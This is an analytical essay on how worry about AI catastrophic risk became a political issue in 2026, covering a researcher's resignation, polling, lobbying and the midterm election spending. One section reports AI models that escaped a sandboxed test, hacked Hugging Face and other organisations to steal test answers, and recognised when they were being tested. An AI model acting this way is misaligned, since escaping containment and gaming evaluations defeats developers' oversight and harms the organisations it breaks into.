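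Hubinger's endorsement gave reporters an estimate of the chance of extinction from someone still responsible for safety at the company, which they had not had in earlier cases. But the endorsement and the post appeared on the same evening, so we cannot use view counts to separate their effects.

The July letter is the most informative comparison. When it came out, most Americans already opposed local data centres, the incidents were in the news, and the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. All three favourable conditions were present, yet the letter had nothing like the same effect, so something else must have mattered too. Coxon's message was simpler, more frightening and more personal. He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and gave up money to say so, while the signatories asked the US government to support "technical and governance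 tools" for pacing AI research.

He may also have been lucky. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download any they liked. Most participants belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but the popularity of the rest depended heavily on who happened to choose first.

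Five warnings are too few to rule out luck. If every such warning had the same one-in-five chance of spreading widely, exactly one out of five would do so about 41% of the time. The public mood in 2026 and Hubinger's reply probably improved Coxon's chances, but the comparison cannot show by how much. Campaigners cannot assume that the next resignation will have a similar effect.

### What happened to the attention?

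Many Americans were worried about AI before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The post may have changed what people talked about more than what they believed. By 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) was reporting that worries about AI had boiled over at work and around the dinner table.

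The surge also had more than one cause. OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings a few days before the resignation. Company heads then added to the attention by calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A poll taken in mid-September therefore measured the combined effect of several warnings.

Broad measures of opinion barely moved. In a survey published in June, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the AP-NORC poll found almost the same share in late September. By October, commentators were asking what the alarm had led to. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can advertise the technology's power. SmarterArticles asked why so many people who feared extinction had done nothing about it. In the Cygnal poll in November, hardly anyone said AI had decided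 their vote.

Downs's cycle fits this only in part. As he would expect, the alarm was sudden and followed years in which mainly specialists worried. But his second stage also includes confidence that the country can soon solve the problem, and there was little such confidence in September. Forlini complained that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. If there was no early optimism, disappointment may play a smaller part in any decline than it does in Downs's account.

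News about AI risk also continued. In the autumn, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, ran headlines about the resignation, then about talks between the United States and China, an agreement between six AI companies and the White House, fears of AI-driven hacking, the midterms, and lawsuits over loss of control. A specialist newsletter would cover AI whether or not the public was interested, so these headlines do not measure public attention. They show that reporters had new material, which Downs thought could keep an issue alive for longer.

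Three months is too short to test Downs's model, because the cycle it describes has no fixed length. The model will look right if the share of people who name AI unprompted falls during 2027 while AI systems keep improving, but it will be missing something important about AI if each new incident brings attention back to a higher level than before.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards and was testing their hacking skills in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. No one had told them to do so, and OpenAI took several days to realise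 they had escaped. Anthropic then searched its records and found that several of its models had hacked into three organisations, as early as April. The damage appears to have been limited.

Researchers were alarmed because the models had used methods nobody asked for and the companies had failed to contain the models or notice quickly. The incidents "spooked the industry", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. The employees' letter appeared on 28 July. One of Lambert's readers, citing a report by the research groups METR and Redwood, pointed out that the models had known Hugging Face was off limits.

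Experts still disagreed about what the incidents meant. Lambert saw models trying to complete an assigned task with skills their makers did not know about, a problem he thinks people can solve. The Center for AI Safety saw early evidence of behaviour that could become catastrophic in more capable systems. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ on whether such behaviour will get harder to control as the models improve.

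The public had much less to react to. Most people had never heard of Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and there was nothing to film. A machine breaking into a company to cheat on a test worries people who know how hard that should have been, but to others it may sound like a prank. The incidents also didn't meet Birkland's condition of simultaneous discovery, because OpenAI and Anthropic investigated before telling the public. Anthropic announced the April intrusions about three months after they happened. On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, Americans held 142 protests in 42 states, but these were against data centres.

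An obscure incident can matter later if someone credible explains it. The July incidents had more political effect in September, when insiders used them as evidence. Marks mentioned models that had "hacked their way out" of tests, and Coxon told Axios that the danger had been evident in the recent cyber incidents. Similarly, thalidomide changed little in Washington until a senator's staff took the story to a reporter.

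### Six possible events

The table compares six kinds of event using Birkland's traits and Stone's point about blame. The entries are judgements, and events of each kind could vary greatly in scale.

| Event | Would the public see it? | Victims | Is the cause clear? | Who would be blamed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly misuse, such as an engineered disease | Yes, once people fall ill | Possibly thousands or more | No, because AI's part would be hard to prove | The attackers first |
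| Large cyberattack | Yes, if hospitals or power fail | Many, though few might die | Partly | Criminals or a foreign state |
| Visible loss of control | Yes, if it harms outsiders | From none to many | Mostly, if records show that nobody ordered it | The developer |
| Sudden job losses | Yes, but over months | Possibly millions | No, because a recession looks similar | Employers, AI companies and the government |
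| Insider disclosure | Yes, if it spreads | None yet | Only if there are documents | The company |
| Near miss | Often not | None | Partly | The company, or nobody |

Deadly misuse could produce the most victims of these events, yet people might still learn little about AI from it. Investigators would have to establish that the attackers used a model and that they would have failed without it. Such investigations can take years. After the anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, early suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq, and the FBI concluded only in 2008 that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. By then, the government had greatly expanded research on dangerous germs in response to the attacks, and more laboratories were handling them.

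A cyberattack has the same weakness, because people usually blame whoever carried it out. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. It used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea, and the NSA faced little public anger. A company whose model helped an attacker could likewise argue that someone else had abused its tool.

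A cyberattack might change policy quickly if someone deliberately used an open model, which anyone can download and alter, to hack a company. Lambert, who supports open models, expects that such an attack would lead to severe restrictions on them. The remedy would be easy to name, and the largest AI companies would have less reason to resist it because they mostly keep their own models closed. But these restrictions would do nothing about a closed model that escapes from its developer, as happened in July.

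Job losses would affect far more voters, but they would happen gradually and have several possible causes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI agents had wiped $2 trillion off the value of software companies in ten weeks, but two months later AI still ranked low among voters' priorities. Falling share prices hurt far fewer people than redundancies would, so this is weak evidence about how voters would respond to mass unemployment. Even if job losses made AI a leading issue, voters might ask for wage support or retraining and have little interest in preventing a catastrophe.

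An insider disclosure works best when it includes proof. In 2021, Frances Haugen left Facebook with thousands of pages of internal documents. Some showed that the company's own researchers thought Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, so reporters and senators could quote the documents against the company. Coxon, by contrast, offered an informed opinion about the future. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, carries an automatically generated label classing his resignation as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. A memo showing that executives knew about a specific danger and hid it would give the public a much clearer story. Even proof does not guarantee a law. In 2024, the Senate passed a bill to protect children online, but the House did not.

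Near misses can even reassure people. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in experiments about hurricane risk that people were less likely to buy flood insurance if they learned that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms. The effect weakened or reversed when the description stressed how close the damage had come. Similarly, describing July as "the damage was limited" suggests that the system coped, while "the models were loose for days" suggests that everyone was lucky. Three Mile Island's health effects were close to those of a near miss, but residents had fled and an organised movement was there to say how much worse the accident could have been.

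On these criteria, a visible loss of control would be the most likely to focus attention on AI catastrophic risk itself. It would need identifiable victims outside the company and records showing that no person had ordered the AI to cause the harm. For example, a model might shut down a hospital's computers while pursuing an unrelated task. The event would be easy to explain, and the developer would have trouble blaming anyone else. Misuse and job losses could easily harm more people, but each would give politicians something other than AI to argue about.

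### Would people understand the warning in time?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an event serious enough to change minds but small enough to recover from. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the Hugging Face attack one and urged the government to act before a disaster. The hope is reasonable, because today's AI systems make mistakes that people can detect, and in July researchers got a real failure to study with little harm done.

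But people can misread a warning. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing said existing procedures would have let the pilots regain control. An internal analysis by the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the regulator let the planes keep flying. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people, and countries around the world grounded the aircraft within days. Aviation has experienced investigators, flight recorders and a strong safety culture, but regulators still didn't ground the MAX after the first crash.

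People may also blame the person closest to the accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety practices and the inattentive employee at the wheel, but prosecutors charged only the employee. After an AI accident, a developer could similarly blame a customer who gave careless instructions or ignored a warning.

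If the model or the attackers were foreign, the response might increase the danger. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on open Chinese models in July 2026. After an attack that used one, obvious steps would include a ban and a push to stay ahead of China by building more powerful American systems faster. Campaigners for a slowdown would then have to argue against the national mood created by the attack.

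Timing is the hardest problem. Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez accident, even though bills had already been written. AI companies work much faster. Nolan reports that on 28 August, six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The Center for AI Safety thinks that making computer systems secure enough to contain AI will take years and that capabilities will advance faster than security does. A capable enough system might also avoid visible failures until it was too late to stop it. Coxon told Axios that models already recognise when they are being tested and reason about it, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

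A campaign that relies on a warning event therefore needs four things to go right. The warning must come early enough, people must identify the right cause, a suitable remedy must be ready, and governments must adopt it before attention fades. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and the four are probably linked, since a clear cause makes a remedy easier to pass.

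Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a different doubt in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works largely by making it socially acceptable to react, and that no event would do this for advanced AI. The September episode is partial evidence against him. After it, senators from both parties could talk about extinction without sounding eccentric, although most voters had not yet reacted.

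Some of these obstacles can be reduced before anything happens. Investigators can usually establish the cause of an air crash eventually, because aircraft carry recorders and an independent agency has the right to examine them. AI companies also keep records of what their models do, but in July the companies read them first and decided what to announce. If outside investigators could obtain those records within days, it would be much harder for a company to blame a customer, or for a government to blame a foreign rival, when the evidence showed otherwise.

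## Who would have to take up the issue, and who would resist?

A warning or an accident changes little unless someone uses it to press for a law. In the United States and Britain, the people using them to press for laws on AI catastrophic risk are mostly AI researchers, a few politicians and some small campaign groups. Unions, churches and parents' groups could bring in far more people, but so far they have mainly taken up near-term harms. The best-funded opponents are investors and executives from the AI industry, although others in the industry pay for campaigns in favour of regulation.

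### Insiders and scientists

Company insiders are credible because they know things that outsiders can't check, but they have a lot to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Employees who stay keep their pay and some influence but have to be more careful. The letter that more than 1,000 of them signed in July 2026 asked only for tools to pace AI research.

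Independent scientists risk less by taking up the issue. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined more than 800 other prominent people in calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until the public consented and scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Scientists can make a danger credible, as they did with ozone depletion, but they can't offer politicians votes.

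### Politicians

A politician who takes up AI safety early can become nationally known for it. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and a narrower one that became law in 2025. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that both men announced campaigns for the US House of Representatives in the same week. But the industry may spend millions of dollars to defeat such a candidate, as it did with Bores.

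Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race in November, went further. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence. But he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, so his victory shows only that a candidate can support a ban and still win a competitive state. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after publicly defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These cases suggest that the political risk is tolerable, although politicians who expected to lose support over such positions would probably have avoided them.

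### What ControlAI achieved in Britain

ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started approaching legislators directly in December 2024. About three of its staff wrote to MPs and members of the House of Lords, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and the government should deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

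By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters then signed. But the more than 10,000 emails sent by members of the public produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

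Both authors disclose a conflict of interest, as members of a group that works with ControlAI. Fortune (2026) independently reported more than 125 supporters in July. The latest count, on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page in August, was still "over 125" in Britain, with more than 30 in Canada. Either recruitment had slowed since May or ControlAI had not updated its rounded figure.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in a year, about twice as many MPs as ControlAI had after sixteen months, but the referendum was already popular. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign had a much larger effect.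 About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began.

ControlAI has not yet changed a law. Its supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven MPs proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

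That letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, which asked for something the government had already promised. ControlAI deliberately started with the easier request. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the group moving on to request a prohibition as politicians came to understand the subject.

Ministers remain the main obstacle, and the industry meets them far more often than ControlAI does. Official records for the fifteen months to the end of 2025 list at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. The results of its lobbying suggest that many politicians had not taken a position on extinction risk because nobody had asked them to. Asking them is useful preparation for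 a policy window, but it doesn't make AI risk a mass issue.

### Who could bring in a crowd?

Protest groups are still tiny. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. Its British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. The branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when its organiser took over, and attendance has since doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would take about eight years to grow from 50 to the 750,000 or more who marched for the nuclear freeze in New York.

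In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* featured a campaign called Team Human, though it is too early to judge its results. A month later, the newsletter reported that "AI safety advocates clash over strategy". Groups that lobby officials and groups that protest against those officials can help each other, but can also undermine each other if politicians treat them as one movement.

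Unions already have members, money and local branches, which the safety groups mostly lack. Hollywood writers and actors won limits on the use of AI through strikes in 2023, and the actors' union supported Wiener's first safety bill, which was about catastrophic harm. But a union has to put its members' pay and jobs first, and those interests conflict. For example, electricians and construction workers get work from data centres that other union members oppose.

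Churches have moral authority and reach people who would never join an AI group. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of the challenges AI poses to human dignity, justice and labour. The bishops of Oxford and Hereford, who sat in the House of Lords, signed ControlAI's statement. Such support takes little effort from a church leader. Organising congregations, as churches did during the nuclear freeze campaign, would take much more, and members might see extinction risk as a distraction from poverty or war.

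Parents' groups have a more immediate grievance. Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself, and she testified before a Senate panel in 2025. Child-safety campaigners also helped to beat the industry in Congress that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But parents can want to protect children from chatbots without believing that AI could end humanity. Some groups try to connect these constituencies. The voter guide from the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, mentions teenagers, job losses and data centres in a single appeal to elect politicians who will regulate AI.

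### The industry's money

Leading the Future, the largest network opposed to strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025, the month after that Senate vote, with about $100 million. It works mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of an investment firm, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

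The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its method came from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the industry builds a large fund, punishes politicians who support rules it dislikes, and gives money to possible allies in both parties. The threat alone can deter other politicians, since a state legislator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to introduce a bill.

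Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a linked nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. AI Directory, summarising an article in The Verge, put the nonprofit's funds in early 2026 at $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funds a smaller group, You Can Push Back, which also focuses on AI regulation.

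Leading the Future softened its message during 2026. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. In June, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its main demand had not changed, since a national law would still override the states. Its advertisements, like Public First's, largely avoided the subject of AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

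The money also became harder to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million by the end of the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. The table shows some of the main contests, using figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

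| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
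| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat was less of a victory for the industry than it looks, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped, but Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, which could also explain his rise.

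Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, though estimates of the amount vary (White's is nearly $4.1 million). The data centre industry also supported Darline Graham there in its first election spending, according to Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998. Andrews's campaign used its website *Data Center Darline* (2026) to attack tax breaks, higher utility bills and money from Big Tech.

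### Why these results are weak evidence about voters

A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 43 winners out of 50, or 86%, even if its money changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats may therefore have been a cheap way to gain allies in Congress as well as a response to public anger.

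Losses can be misleading in the same way. Democrats won control of Congress, so a group that had backed Republicans in close races would probably have lost most of them whatever voters thought of AI. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Big spenders generally did badly that night. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes losses by Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and by two billionaires who ran for office.

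The South Carolina result offers a slightly better test, because Graham can be compared with another Republican on the same ballot. She ran about 10 points behind Alan Wilson, the party's candidate for governor, so a national swing to the Democrats cannot be the whole explanation. Anger about data centres could have contributed, but *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) gives several other reasons. Graham was a political newcomer whom Donald Trump had promoted after the death of her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham. Many Republicans resented this, and some organised a write-in campaign for the man she had beaten in the primary.

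Voters also often had no way to express a view on AI. In New York they chose between two supporters of regulation, and elsewhere many saw advertisements that did not mention AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, which is plausible but is weak evidence about fear of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's headline, "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", is accurate about some of the winners but does not show that backing regulation helped them win.

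Even if AI decided very few votes, the results may still affect politicians. Much of a super PAC's power comes from politicians' fear of it, and the South Carolina race showed that a candidate could use the industry's money against the opponent it supported. If legislators now worry less about Leading the Future, more of them may introduce safety bills.

### The companies that warn and build

AI companies are unusual opponents because their own leaders have helped to publicize the risk. DuPont initially called the research on CFCs speculative, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have said that their technology could cause human extinction, and ControlAI quotes them in its statement. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the industry slow down collectively. OpenAI's leaders have also issued warnings, but its president funds the main campaign against strict regulation.

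People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. A warning from an AI company can invite regulation, lawsuits and difficult questions from its staff. But it can also make the product sound powerful, attract investors, and encourage rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The RUSI commentary makes nearly the opposite complaint, that chief executives who once acknowledged the risk now "cloud the issue" to avoid regulation.

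An employee who resigns and gives up most of their wealth to speak freely about the danger provides stronger evidence of sincerity than a chief executive who makes a speech. Some invented percentages show why. Suppose 60% of executives who believed in the danger would warn the public, and 30% of those who did not would do so for publicity. Someone who began with even odds that an executive was sincere should raise the estimate to about 67% after hearing a warning. Now suppose 10% of sincere employees would give up most of their wealth to speak freely, but only 1% of insincere ones would. Someone who began with even odds that an employee was sincere should raise the estimate to about 91% after seeing that sacrifice.

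Marketing is a reasonable explanation for some warnings about AI, but it cannot account for those from people like Kokotajlo or from scientists who own no shares in AI companies. The industry's super PACs also kept AI out of most of their advertisements, which suggests that they did not expect talk of AI to win over voters, though it may still impress investors. Whether a warning is true also does not depend on the speaker's sincerity or commercial motives.

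A better test of a company is whether it accepts burdens that its rivals do not. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action partly pass this test, because the rules the group supports would restrict Anthropic too. Its proposal for a collective slowdown is weaker evidence, since it would not bind Anthropic unless other companies agreed. Critics accused the company of recklessness in November as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

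The companies' warnings about the technology they are building are useful but awkward for campaigners. The warnings provide quotations that opponents find hard to dismiss, and they divide the industry, as the supermarkets' withdrawal divided the supporters of GM food in Europe. But voters can reasonably ask why anyone who believes the warnings would keep building. The companies usually answer that a less careful rival would build it anyway. That is an argument for binding rules on every company, yet some of the same companies' investors and executives are paying to keep those rules light.

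## Which framings turn worry about AI into political action?

Framing an issue means presenting it as mainly about one aspect, such as jobs or extinction. In tests that rank messages about AI, human extinction has come last, behind harms closer to people's daily lives. The largest AI-related movement in the United States, the opposition to data centres, also focuses on effects people can see, hear or find on their electricity bills. Campaigners who want to prevent a catastrophe disagree about whether to campaign on such effects too.

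### What the message tests measured

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the best-known test. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times.

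The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last with most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how compelling each one is. Suppose everyone rated a jobs message at 8.0 out of 10, a children message at 7.9, a weapons message at 7.8 and an extinction message at 7.7. Whenever those four appeared together, everyone would choose extinction as the least compelling, even though they rated it almost as highly as the others. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the test had to do either. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it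 was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore not be the best at producing action.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. Without it, people chose mental health messages as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling. Better wording might have improved the result for existential risk too. The result for weapons also matters because an AI-assisted attack with such a weapon could itself be a catastrophe, so the test is stronger evidence against talk of extinction than against talk of catastrophe in general.

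Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike any they have experienced. The nuclear freeze movement is a counterexample to the first reason, but they reply that Americans in 1983 already knew about Hiroshima. This implies that the main obstacle is the lack of a real example rather than the subject of death.

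Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its funding proposal on Manifund, it described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their participation. In a 2026 trial, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

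Extinction came last in both countries, which makes that result more believable. The top of the ranking is less certain. Jobs came first in the American test, but that test had no environmental theme. In Britain, jobs came well behind the environment.

### What a real incident adds

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest how arguments about catastrophic risk could become more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants show their reactions by turning a dial up or down as they listen.

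The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's models escaping from a test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and several brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

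The script that worked began with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the Hugging Face story, then to possible catastrophes, and finished with specific laws. Conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

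Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, the second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The news had also changed between the rounds. A randomised trial that told only half the participants about the Hugging Face incident would show how much the story itself mattered. The result is still plausible, because the incident provides the real example that extinction messages lack.

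### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read the headlines and opening paragraphs of five news stories about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read nothing.

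The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

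This is good evidence that one kind of worry does not simply push out the other in a person's mind, but it is weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction stories might still affect funding, expertise and what regulators pay attention to. A legislature that spends a month on one bill also has a month less for others.

### An evening at Harvard

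A longer argument can change some people's estimates of the risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

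The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The audience was also unusual, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book on AI killing everyone. Before it began, 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same sentence. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the event may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Some respondents may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to the speaker,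 who was one of the study's authors.

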